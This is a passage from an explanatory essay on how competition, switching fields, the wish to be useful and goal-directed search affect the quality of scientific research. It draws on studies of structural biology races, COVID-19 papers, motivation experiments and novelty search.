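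Hill and Stein tested the effect of competition directly in a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those asked to imagine a project likely to appear in a top journal put the chance of a competing team at 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent among those who imagined one for a middling journal. Hill and Stein also told respondents, at random, that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with a drop of 3.4 per cent on an index of six kinds of check and of between 5 and 10 per cent for repeating key experiments or running extra ones.

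More than 8,000 researchers across ten fields, from ecology to social psychology, also completed the survey. In every field, people who expected a rival planned to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. But a project's importance raised expected competition most in structural biology, so it probably affects quality less in other fields. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied.

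Hill and Stein point out that the mechanism works only in fields where researchers agree on which problems are important, are much worse off if they lose a race, and can reliably improve their work by taking more time. Structural biology meets all three conditions. Everyone can see which proteins lack a solved structure, and patient work produces a better model. In a new field where people disagree about what matters, researchers may seldom race each other.

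### What the hurry costs

Despite their lower scores, the structures are good enough for some purposes, such as understanding roughly what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit a protein takes more detail. By one published standard, about 35 per cent of the structures from ordinary laboratories had X-ray data too coarse for this, and about 45 per cent had a model that fitted the data too poorly.

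Later teams close about three-quarters of the gap in quality with improved structures. But a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, so the second team pays most of the costs again. The first improved structure appears after 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

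The range is wide because it is unclear which repeats were repairs. The lowest figure is based on about 19,000 structures at $80,000 each, and the highest on about 55,000 at $160,000. Even the lower count may include work that would have happened without racing, because later scientists had better equipment or wanted the protein for a different experiment. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from having a rough structure early. It is more useful as a sign that the waste runs to billions of dollars than as a measure of how much a funder could save.

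Structural biologists once had an informal way to prevent rushed work. If a team announced that it had crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Competition was useful before that point, when nobody knew who would manage to grow a crystal, but a second team added little afterwards. The custom left people free to choose important proteins and removed the reason to rush once they had a crystal. It broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

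### What losing a race costs

The pressure to hurry depends on how much a scientist loses by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's came out, so both had essentially finished. The winner was hard to predict from the teams' records, though the outcome wasn't strictly random.

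Losing papers were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published, but nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. They received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners, or 44 per cent of the pair's total, whereas the loser in the simplified case above got nothing. Adjusting for where the papers appeared reduced the difference in citations to 4 per cent, so most of the gap came from the journal.

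Scientists who lost a race received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers to the field received 34 per cent fewer. Reputation also affected who got the credit. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it received 65 per cent of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent. A young researcher in a little-known laboratory therefore has the most to fear from a race, and may have the strongest reason to rush.

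Scientists also overestimate the danger of being scooped. In a survey, 822 structural biologists put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but the actual rate was about 3 per cent. They expected the scooped paper to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, nearly three times the actual difference.

A small change to the simplified case shows how much this mistake could matter. Suppose credit loses value at 20 per cent a year even when there are no rivals, because people would rather have it sooner. Without rivals, the best quality to stop at is then 0.83. If rivals finish first at a rate of 1 per year and the loser gets 21 per cent less credit than the winner, the best quality drops only to 0.80. But if scientists believe the loser gets 59 per cent less, they stop at 0.65. With these numbers, most of the drop in quality comes from an exaggerated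 fear of losing, which journals and senior scientists could reduce by telling people the true figures. However, the example uses only citations, and scientists may worry much more about losing a job or prize.

### When people leave their own subject

Scientists who switch to an important problem from other work may do worse research even if nobody is racing them. Myers showed how much money it takes to get scientists to switch. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied what happens to their research afterwards.

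They measured how far each paper was from its author's recent work by comparing the journals cited in each. A score of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a score of 1 means it cites none of them. Suppose a scientist's earlier papers divided their citations equally between two journals. If the new paper divides its citations equally between one of those journals and a third, it scores 0.5. For patents, they compared technology classes instead.

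They applied this to 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, counting papers in the top 5 per cent as hits. Papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work were hits 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those that moved furthest. Patents also had less impact the further inventors moved, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades.

People whose research is going badly may be more likely to change subject, which would make moving look worse than it is. But the team found the same penalty when they compared different papers by the same researcher. They also looked at people who moved because of an outside event, such as the retraction of a paper they had been building on, and again found that larger moves led to less impact. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole penalty, though these results don't show what does. Newcomers may lack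 skill, or readers may pay less attention to people they don't know.

Other research partly supports the result. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same biomedical researchers at different times and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in specialisation was associated with about 25 per cent more citations per paper. The benefit was smaller later in a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others in roughly their first 12 years, but more than others after that. Experienced scientists may lose less by switching, or success may give them the freedom to switch. The pivot study found a penalty at every career stage, but both results can be true, because the topic-switching study measures how many papers people write and includes switches between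 closely related topics.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data but questioned the team's use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. It also said that the team had not sufficiently explored the benefits of moving to a new subject, and that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty. A researcher's first paper in a new subject may do badly while the fifth does well, in which case the penalty partly reflects the time it takes to learn the subject.

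### Whether the move is still worth it

During the COVID-19 pandemic, thousands of researchers began studying the disease at once because the world needed them to. Hill, Yin and colleagues found that papers about COVID-19 received far more citations than other papers, but among the COVID-19 papers, those by researchers who had moved further from their previous work did less well.

A researcher can therefore suffer the penalty and still be right to move. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a scientist's papers normally have a 5 per cent chance of becoming hits. Working on an urgent problem triples that chance, but being new to the subject halves it. The scientist's chance is then 7.5 per cent, which is lower than a specialist's 15 per cent but higher than before. Comparing newcomers with specialists shows who does the best work on a problem, but a scientist deciding whether to move should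 compare the new work with what they would otherwise have done.

If hits are a fair measure of value, the figures for all papers suggest that a paper furthest from a researcher's earlier work is worth about 30 per cent of one that stays close to it. The new problem would therefore have to be about 3.4 times as important to justify the move. A fashionable topic is unlikely to be that much more important, though a pandemic easily could be. Smaller moves require a much smaller gain in importance.

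Citations may understate the value of a move. An engineer who works out how to make a ventilator from cheap parts may save lives but get few citations. Someone who moves to a neglected subject will have few colleagues there to cite them. One person's citation record also doesn't capture the benefit of having researchers try different approaches. But citation habits don't fully explain the penalty, because Hill, Yin and colleagues also found that papers with larger moves were harder to publish and patents with larger moves had less market impact.

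Citation counts can also overstate the value of a researcher's move to a new topic. In an emergency, many people cite whatever exists on the subject, including weak early studies. The high citation counts of COVID-19 papers therefore show demand for work on the topic and can't establish that the research was sound.

A *Nature* editorial responding to the study argued that institutions should encourage and reward a willingness to explore new fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. That makes sense where existing rewards stop people from making valuable moves. But rewarding every move would also give people a reason to leave subjects they are good at for ones that are no more important.

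### How careful was the COVID-19 research?

In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) scored the methods of 686 COVID-19 clinical papers that had appeared by 14 May 2020. They matched 539 of these with papers of the same study type published in the same journals a year earlier. Journals accepted the COVID-19 papers after a median of 13 days, compared with 110 days for the earlier papers.

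| Type of study | Number of pairs | COVID-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case series, which describe patients without a comparison group | 277 | 3.3 out of 5 | 4.3 out of 5 |
| Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time | 174 | 5.8 out of 8 | 7.1 out of 8 |
| Case–control studies, which compare people with and without a condition | 32 | 5.4 out of 8 | 6.6 out of 8 |
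| Studies of diagnostic tests | 53 | 23% had a low risk of bias | 45% had a low risk of bias |

Some of the gap was unavoidable. One item on the checklists was whether researchers had followed patients for long enough, and nobody could have followed a COVID-19 patient for a year by May 2020. Among case series, 57 per cent of the COVID-19 papers met the follow-up standard, compared with 97 per cent of the earlier ones. This item accounts for about two-fifths of the difference in case series scores. But the COVID-19 papers also did worse on things researchers can do well even when a disease is new, such as selecting patients. Among the other types of study, researchers had calculated in advance how many patients they needed in only 1.5 per cent of the COVID-19 papers, compared with 11.5 per cent of the earlier ones.

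A comparison with earlier papers can't rule out that the pandemic disrupted all research. Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Following the science?*, instead compared COVID-19 papers with others from the same months in four leading medical journals. They judged 33 per cent of the COVID-19 papers to have a low risk of bias, compared with 73 per cent of the others. The COVID-19 papers included far fewer randomised trials, which are usually more reliable, but the gap remained among observational studies, where the figures were 32 and 61 per cent. Seven of the 54 COVID-19 papers, and none of the others, later needed a major correction or a retraction.

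Neither study recorded whether the authors had changed subject, so neither can show how much of the problem came from hurry and how much from inexperience. Jung and colleagues found that, among case series and cohort studies, the COVID-19 papers that journals accepted fastest had lower scores, which suggests that haste contributed. The journals were in a hurry too, so not all of the haste came from the scientists. A rough early description of a new disease may also be more useful to a doctor than a careful one six months later.

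The harm was clearer when weak evidence influenced what other people did. Early reports, based on little data, suggested that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine helped patients. By the end of June 2020, researchers had registered 230 trials of it for COVID-19, and Jung and colleagues cite an evidence review that found no benefit. The RECOVERY trial in Britain was also urgent, and its only purpose was to find treatments that worked. It randomly assigned thousands of hospital patients to different treatments under one simple plan, and its organisers released major results before journal publication. Within a few months, the trial showed that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths and that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, did.

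## Does wanting to be useful crowd out curiosity?

Researchers may do worse work when they hope for too much from it, even if they have no rivals or deadlines. Olivia Prior, a biomedical engineer finishing her doctorate at a cancer institute in Barcelona, describes this in The Cancer Researcher's *The Curiosity-Impact Paradox* (2025). She would start a project hoping to help cure cancer, make good progress, realise the result would fall short of her hopes, and drop it for something else.

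One of Prior's projects was about the variation within a tumour. Doctors mostly use the size of a solid tumour to judge whether a treatment is working, and she hoped to show that the variation matters too. She spent months trying to understand why her algorithms behaved as they did. When she came to write up the results, she couldn't see how they would cure anyone, decided they weren't worth a paper, and moved on. She says she is most productive when she isn't thinking about impact at all.

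Prior's hopes didn't stop her from being curious, since the algorithms absorbed her for months. But at the end, she compared her modest result with those enormous hopes and kept it to herself. She also thinks her expectations may have been raised by outside pressure, including grant applications that push scientists to promise revolutionary results and people who keep asking whether she is close to a cure. This is only one story, and she wrote it for a competition tied to the #KeepResearchCurious campaign, which was likely to attract stories like it.

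The psychological theory of crowding-out might explain such experiences. Crowding-out happens when an outside reward, demand or control weakens someone's intrinsic motivation, which is their motivation to do something because it is interesting in itself. For crowding-out to make impact-minded research worse, the wish to help would have to act like an outside reward, weaken the researcher's interest, and thereby harm the work. There is good evidence that some rewards weaken interest. But the evidence that losing interest harms creative work is mixed, and the wish to help doesn't seem to act like a reward.

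### How a reward can weaken interest

The theory comes mainly from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, psychologists at the University of Rochester. They argue that people need to feel that they choose what they do and that they are good at it. A reward that feels like control, such as a laboratory head's bonus for every paper finished by Friday, makes people feel less free, so they lose interest. A reward that people take mainly as a sign that they have done well, such as an unexpected prize for an elegant experiment, makes them feel more competent, which can protect or even increase their interest.

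In a typical test, people work on an enjoyable puzzle, and some of them get a reward for it. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzle and other things to do, offers no further reward, and secretly times how long they keep working on the puzzle. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined the results of 128 studies. The table shows the effect of each kind of reward in standard deviations.

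| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on their free choice to continue | Effect on the interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Take part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finish the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Do the task well | −0.28 | No significant drop |

If the times follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 means that about 66 per cent of unrewarded people would stay with the puzzle longer than the average rewarded person, compared with 50 per cent if rewards had no effect. For a drop of 0.15, the figure is 56 per cent. The effect is moderate when experimenters watch what people do and small when they ask people about their interest. Positive feedback increased interest.

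Cameron and Pierce's 1994 meta-analysis found that the negative effect of rewards on intrinsic motivation was minimal and mostly unimportant for schools. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) called that analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. Both sides had a position to defend, and further meta-analyses did not settle the argument.

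Averages like these depend on which tasks the analysts include. Suppose a reward lowers interest by 0.4 standard deviations in an enjoyable puzzle and raises it by 0.2 in a dull one. The average would be a drop of 0.4 across enjoyable puzzles alone, but only 0.1 across equal numbers of both. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* that most of the evidence for crowding-out comes from tasks that people enjoyed from the start, while much of what people do at work and school isn't fun. Research includes both enjoyable tasks, such as working out what a protein does, and dull ones, such as labeling tubes.

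The puzzle experiments also measure interest after the reward has stopped. Most researchers keep receiving a salary, so a drop in interest once rewards stop might not change what they do during the working day. It would matter more for a problem they think about at weekends or might keep working on after the grant runs out.

### Does interest lead to better work?

Cerasoli and colleagues combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, covering 212,468 people, to test whether interest predicts how well people perform. The correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

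Interest was more closely related to the quality of people's work than to the quantity. For quality, such as the creativity of a product or the standard of a research proposal, the correlation was 0.35, based on 34 samples and 8,926 people. For quantity, such as the number of problems solved, it was 0.26, based on 78 samples and 185,323 people. Differences in interest therefore account for about 12 per cent of the variation in quality and 7 per cent of the variation in quantity. Two very large samples supplied about three-quarters of the people in the quantity figure, so it is weaker evidence about the other 76 samples than it appears.

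The team then compared interest with incentives, using an earlier meta-analysis for the effects of pay. Interest predicted quality better than incentives did, but incentives were the better predictor of quantity. This suggests that paying researchers per paper would increase the number of papers without improving their quality.

Cerasoli and colleagues also found that interest predicted performance less well when a reward depended directly on performance, like a sales commission, than when the connection was loose, as with a basic salary. They call this crowding-out, but it can happen without anyone losing interest. If a bonus makes bored people work as hard as keen ones, interest will no longer predict who does best.

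Real crowding-out can also occur without reducing output. Suppose a bonus gets someone to produce 10 more units of work but also makes the job less enjoyable, which reduces output by 4 units. The person is less interested in the work but still produces 6 more units than before.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Only five of the studies changed people's interest experimentally, too few to analyse separately. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, so interest and good performance probably each contribute to the other.

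### Pay, judgement and creativity

Researchers mostly study originality, which is only one kind of quality. Psychologists have run many experiments on creativity, and *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention* (Grant and Berry, 2011) summarises those that also measured people's interest or tried to change it.

Teresa Amabile ran several of the best-known experiments. In 1979 she asked female students to make collages, and told some of them to expect an evaluation. Students who didn't expect one reported more interest, and artists judged their collages more creative. In 1985 she asked young creative writers for two poems, and had some of them think about external reasons for writing before the second. Their second poems were less creative than those of writers who hadn't thought about reasons. But thinking about the pleasures of writing didn't lead to better poems.

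The poetry experiment is the closest to Prior's complaint, because only the writers' thoughts differed. It suggests that dwelling on what you might gain from a piece of work can make it less original, but it doesn't show that dwelling on how the work might benefit other people has the same effect.

Other experiments found that rewards and evaluation can help. In 2009 Eisenberger and Aselage asked students to invent titles for a short story and offered some of them a reward for creativity. The reward increased those students' interest and the creativity of their titles. In a 2001 experiment by Shalley and Perry-Smith, students solved business problems more creatively when they expected an evaluation that would give them useful information than when they expected one meant to control them. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade game, players whose pay depended on later profits did better than those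 on a fixed wage.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the reward is for. Sauermann and Cohen (2010) report in *What Makes Them Tick?* that some scholars think performance pay pushes people towards quick, incremental solutions, while others think it can increase creativity if it explicitly rewards new ideas. Both could be right, since a student paid for finishing a collage has a reason to finish quickly, while one paid for an unusual title has a reason to keep looking for one.

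Interest doesn't explain these results very well. In both the story-title and the business-problem experiments, the change that made people more creative also made them more interested, yet the more interested people were not significantly more creative. Across the studies that Grant and Berry summarise, interest predicted creativity more consistently in art and writing than in business problems. Perry-Smith's 2006 study found no significant relationship between scientists' interest in their work and how creative their supervisors thought they were. So a reward that makes research less enjoyable won't necessarily make it less original.

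### Wanting to help is not an outside reward

Psychologists call doing work because it will help other people prosocial motivation. A chemist who works in the hope that patients will get better is motivated in this way. Nobody offers that hope as a reward or can withdraw it, so it doesn't control the chemist the way a bonus might.

Wanting to help others can still come with pressure. Grant and Berry note that people may want to help because they care about someone, because they think it is right, because they want to keep their place in a group, or because it makes them feel good. Someone who studies malaria because they care about the children who catch it is acting on their own values. Someone who does it to avoid guilt, or because colleagues would disapprove of anything less worthy, may feel controlled even though no money is involved. Deci and Ryan's theory would predict crowding-out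 only in the second case.

Curiosity also keeps people absorbed in the task in front of them, while the wish to help makes them think about a result that may be years away. Prior had to choose between the two motives when she could either keep adjusting her algorithms or publish what she had. But a conflict over how to spend time doesn't mean that strengthening one motive weakens the other.

In surveys, people who care more about helping others tend to be more interested in their work, and we would expect the reverse if the two motives competed. Grant and Berry measured both motives in two workplaces and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.27 between them. Sauermann and Cohen analysed an NSF survey in which 1,707 scientists and engineers said what they valued in a job. Those who cared more about contributing to society also tended to care more about intellectual challenge and independence, with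 a correlation of 0.32 for each.

If these correlations arose because some people give high ratings to everything on a survey, ratings of challenge and of helping society should also have correlated with ratings of salary, but those correlations were close to zero. A more serious problem is that people who love their work may persuade themselves that it is useful. An experiment can rule this out by giving a randomly chosen group a reason to help.

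### Security officers, a water plant and a struggling band

Grant and Berry went further and predicted that wanting to help would make interest more productive. They reasoned that interest draws people to new ideas, many of which are trivial or impractical. They expected people who also want to help to imagine how their ideas look to potential users, and so to choose and develop the useful ones.

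Their first study surveyed 90 security officers at an American military base about why they did their jobs. Nine months later, the officers' supervisors rated how creative they had been, for example in planning for unusual threats or covering thousands of square miles with few staff. Among officers with a strong wish to help others, those whose interest in the work was one standard deviation higher scored about half a point higher for creativity on a seven-point scale. Interest made no difference among officers whose wish to help was weak.

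The second study found almost the same pattern among 111 employees of a water treatment plant. More interested employees were rated more creative only among those who strongly wanted to help, and their habit of taking other people's perspectives seemed to explain why. Wanting to help did not predict creativity by itself. The results imply that, among the least interested employees, those keener to help were rated slightly less creative, though Grant and Berry didn't test that difference.

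The third study was an experiment with 100 students. Each student chose between a "music study" that earlier participants had supposedly found fun and a "recording study" they had supposedly found boring. Everyone chose the music study. The software then assigned about half of them to the recording study, supposedly because the music study was full. In fact, everyone did the same task, which was to think of ways for a local band to make more money.

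Each student also read one of two descriptions of the band. In one, CD sales had fallen by 92 per cent and the six members were struggling to feed their families. In the other, sales had fallen by 7 per cent and the members had good careers in business and law. Two people familiar with the music industry then rated the students' ideas from 1 to 7 without knowing what each student had read.

| | Band had little need of help | Band badly needed help |
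|---|---|---|
| Students thought they had the boring study | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Students thought they had the fun study | 3.81 | 4.96 |

The students who had both an interesting task and a band that needed help had the most creative ideas. Making the task interesting had no significant effect when the band didn't need help.

This experiment also tests crowding-out directly, because it randomly assigned which students had a reason to help. Those who read about the struggling band rated the task 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 7 more interesting than the others did, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. There was no sign that wanting to help had reduced their interest.

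Three studies found that the two motives work better together, but they are weaker evidence than three positive results would usually be, because each only just reached statistical significance. If the true effects are as large as the reported ones, each study had only slightly better than an even chance of reaching significance, and all three would do so about one time in six. When every study in a series barely reaches significance, the true effects are often smaller than the reported ones.

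The "boring" group had also just lost the study they had picked, so some may have been annoyed as well as bored. The judges defined a creative idea as one that was both new and useful, and Grant and Berry acknowledge that they didn't measure the two separately. Wanting to help may have made the students' ideas more practical without making them more original, and originality is what critics of impact-minded research worry about most. Still, if the wish to help had made the ideas much less original, the overall ratings would probably not have risen by more than a point.

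### What inventive scientists care about

Sauermann and Cohen studied working scientists, who are a better guide to research than students. All of them had doctorates and worked in research and development at American companies. In 2001 they rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 to 4, and in 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years. Sauermann and Cohen then compared scientists who differed in one motive but were similar in other ways, including their field, experience, industry and type of work.

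| What the scientists valued | Average importance | Patent applications for each standard deviation of extra importance |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge and independence | 3.75 and 3.56 | 19% more |
| Salary | 3.49 | 16% more |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 | No clear difference |
| Job security | 3.40 | No clear difference |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | 11% fewer |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 | No clear difference |

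The first row fits the view that curious, independent people make better researchers. The second counts against the view that caring about money ruins creative work. However, the salary results may partly reflect differences between companies. When Sauermann and Cohen compared scientists within the same company, the effect of valuing salary fell by almost half, perhaps because people who care about money join firms that pay for patents. The effect of valuing challenge and independence hardly changed.

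Industrial scientists who cared more about contributing to society filed about as many patent applications as those who cared less, with a margin of error from about 9 per cent fewer to 10 per cent more. It was unclear whether they had more or fewer patents that a company had licensed or turned into a product. So if wanting to contribute to society makes industrial scientists less inventive, the effect is probably smaller than the benefit of loving a challenge.

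Patents are an incomplete measure, because someone who wants to help may choose a project that is valuable but hard to patent. Sauermann and Cohen also didn't measure how much scientists wanted to solve practical problems, which is closer to what people usually mean by focusing on impact. They estimated the effect of each motive separately, so they didn't test Grant and Berry's idea that the wish to help makes interest more productive.

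The dates also leave some doubt about cause and effect. The patent count covers the five years up to 2003, so it includes inventions from before the 2001 survey. Some scientists might have come to enjoy a challenge more because they had already invented several things. Sauermann and Cohen looked for signs of this and found that earlier success didn't predict changes in what people valued.

### What scientists will pay for freedom

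Scientists' job choices also reveal what they care about. Some companies let their researchers publish and take part in science outside the firm, while others restrict it. If scientists value this freedom, they should accept lower pay to get it. But companies that do more science may also hire better people, who would earn more anywhere.

Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this selection effect by comparing different job offers made to the same person. Suppose a brilliant biologist is offered $90,000 by a company that allows publishing and $100,000 by one that doesn't, while an average biologist's only offer is $80,000 from another company that doesn't. The brilliant biologist's two offers show that the freedom to publish costs $10,000. Comparing average salaries across all three offers would hide this, because the two jobs without publishing also pay $90,000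 on average.

Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received after postdoctoral research, and found that jobs with more freedom to do science paid less. An employer who takes this freedom away may therefore have to pay more to hire the same people. Curiosity is only part of why scientists accept lower pay, because publishing also brings recognition and makes it easier to find the next job.

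Restricting publication is also different from having a practical purpose. A hospital laboratory can look for treatments and publish everything it learns, and a company can keep abstract research secret. Stern's result gives mission-directed employers a reason to leave scientists as much freedom as they can, but it doesn't suggest that the mission itself puts scientists off.

### From an hour's task to years of research

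Much of the evidence for crowding-out comes from laboratory experiments, and many of the creativity experiments tested students or children on short tasks. The officers, water plant employees and industrial scientists were adults doing their normal jobs, but nobody changed their motives experimentally. The clearest causal evidence therefore comes from the settings least like research.

The effects may well run in the same direction for scientists. A scientist can feel controlled by a bonus just as a student can, and there's no obvious reason why wanting to help would reduce interest in a laboratory but not in a classroom. The size of the effects is much less certain. Researchers have chosen a career that often demands years of training, so most of them probably start with more interest than a student who has agreed to do a puzzle. They therefore have more interest to lose, but their interest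 may also be more stable.

Time could matter even more. The students who helped the struggling band never found out whether their ideas worked, so they couldn't be disappointed. Prior became discouraged after months of work, when she saw how far she was from a cure. A short experiment can't detect this kind of harm, which may be more common than crowding-out in research, where most projects achieve less than people hoped. It also needs a different remedy. Prior decided to count smaller things as impact, such as a method that saves other researchers time or a dead end that others can now avoid.

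Researchers also often have little contact with the people they hope to help, whereas the students had a description of the band and a plea from its singer, and security officers know the people they protect. Grant and Berry warn that it is hard to take the perspective of people you never meet, so the wish to help may improve ideas less when the beneficiaries are anonymous. They cite a 2001 study by Mohrman and colleagues in which academics who took the perspective of practitioners did research that practitioners found more useful. A scientist studying a disease could talk to patients, but someone studying how cells divide may have no particular group to talk to.

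It may also matter when researchers think about usefulness. Prior intends to think about impact mostly when she chooses a project and writes grant applications, and to let curiosity guide her daily work. Amabile suggested in 1996 that people may need intrinsic motivation in the early stages of creative work, which largely determine how new the result is, while other motives can help them finish. These suggestions are compatible, because choosing a question is a different task from thinking of ways to answer it. A researcher could pick a disease because it kills people, follow whatever seems interesting while looking for an explanation, and think about patients again when deciding which ideas to develop.

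## Can aiming straight at a goal make it harder to reach?

Even a curious researcher can miss a discovery by keeping only the ideas that seem to bring a goal closer. A Chinese finger trap is a simple example of this problem. It is a woven tube that grips your fingers when you pull, and you get out by pushing them further in, so anyone who makes only the moves that look like progress stays stuck.

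Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that many ambitious goals work the same way. Reaching a distant goal takes intermediate steps, which they call stepping stones. If those steps don't resemble the goal, a search that keeps only what looks closer to it will discard them and end up at a point where every small change seems to lead away from the goal. You could reward the right steps instead, but only if you already knew what they were.

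### A robot in a maze

The computer scientists Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had to find its way out of a maze. The robot's sensors measured its distance to the walls and showed roughly which way the exit was. A small neural network, a set of weighted connections, turned these readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, searched for a network that could get the robot out.

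The algorithm began with simple networks. Each one steered a robot for a fixed time, and the algorithm scored the network by where the robot finished. It then made slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring networks, sometimes adding connections, and tested those. It repeated this until a robot reached the exit or it had tried 250,000 networks.

Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring and kept everything else the same. In one, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the exit, measured in a straight line. In the other, which they call novelty search, a network scored higher the further its robot finished from the nearest finishing points of other robots. Those points came from the current networks and an archive of unusual earlier attempts. The position of the exit had no effect on this score. As a check, they also ran the algorithm with random scores.

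| What earned a high score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Luck (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit. In the medium maze, rewarding closeness to the exit always worked in the end, but took about 56,000 attempts on average, compared with 18,000 for rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the exit to reach it. Networks that steered robots this way scored badly for closeness, so the algorithm dropped them and did no better than with random scores. With novelty search, a dead end stopped earning high scores once several robots had finished there.

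Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, the robot walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds with networks from novelty search, and 2.9 metres with networks from a search that rewarded distance. Novelty search rewarded falling over in new ways, and some ways of falling were closer to walking than a cautious half-step was.

Novelty search still used some knowledge of the goal, because Lehman and Stanley had to decide which differences between robots mattered. They compared finishing points because the task was to reach a place. When they compared robots only by how far they had finished from the exit, robots in opposite corners could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

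The failure in the hard maze also came from measuring progress badly, which is a different problem from having a goal. Scoring robots by the distance left to walk along the corridors should have led them around the dead ends. Lehman and Stanley would answer that nobody knows the route to solving a really hard problem well enough to measure it. That is often true, but it is a reason to be wary of crude progress reports, not necessarily of missions. A funder can want a cure and still pay for work that has no visible connection to one yet.

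### The skull on Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set, and the software produced slightly different offspring. They could also publish a picture for others to breed from. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people had chosen them because they liked how they looked.

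In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then made the skull a target. They used the same software, but replaced the human visitors with a program that favoured the pictures that best matched the skull. They ran it 20 times for 30,000 generations, with ten times as many pictures in each generation, and it never came close to reproducing the skull. A doughnut doesn't look like a skull, so the program would not have favoured one.

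This comparison favors the visitors, because Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as the target after people had found it. The visitors could also have succeeded by finding a butterfly, a car or something else they liked, but the program had to produce the skull. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that Picbreeder produced the skull only once, but they reply that it kept producing many kinds of interesting pictures, which they consider a better test of a search than whether it can repeat one result.

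That answer suits an art website, but a hospital that needs a treatment for one disease is in the program's position, because an interesting discovery about something else doesn't help its patients. Exploring without a goal may not produce the treatment either, since Picbreeder's visitors were also bad at producing pictures they had chosen in advance. Harold de Vladar, who reviewed the book, tried to breed a flower and gave up after more than 200 clicks.

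### From pictures to cures

Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to much of life, including science, in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. According to the mathematician Reuben Hersh, in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (2015), they hold that people will probably reach a goal much faster by rewarding new and interesting work than by heading straight for it, unless the goal is already within sight. Hersh's examples of hard goals include tackling cancer, poverty and obesity.

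Stanley makes a more modest claim in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 130*). He says that following what is interesting may well solve some important problem, but there is no reason to expect it to solve the one you had in mind. He also warns that this approach is risky and suits people who can accept coming away with nothing. With these limits, the case for curiosity-driven research is still good for a whole country, which can use almost any discovery, but much weaker for a charity that exists to cure one disease.

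His argument is strongest for very distant goals. He imagines someone gathering the cleverest people of 5,000 years ago and telling them to build a computer. They would fail because they lacked electricity and much else. They also wouldn't discover electricity along the way, since nobody could have guessed that a computer needed it. Much later, engineers developed vacuum tubes to detect radio signals, and the early computer ENIAC used more than 18,000 of them.

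The book also objects to choosing research by consensus, arguing that people disagree about which stepping stones are most interesting. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's panels give this some support, since novel proposals did worse when reviewers met to decide jointly.

In a review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Harold de Vladar, who works on evolutionary biology, thinks Stanley and Lehman are largely right. But he calls the book's ideas "largely one-sided" and objects that they stretch a very simple computer model to cover big questions. He also points out that their thesis is hard to argue against because every advance has stepping stones. We can look back from any invention and find something unlikely that it depended on, but such histories, like the Golden Goose stories, leave out the explorations that led nowhere.

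### Where science differs from the maze

Novelty search worked in the hard maze partly because the outer walls limited where a robot could go. Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, so robots could finish somewhere new by wandering into empty space, without learning anything about the maze. They ran each method 100 times. Novelty search solved the maze in 5 runs and the search that aimed for the exit solved it in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

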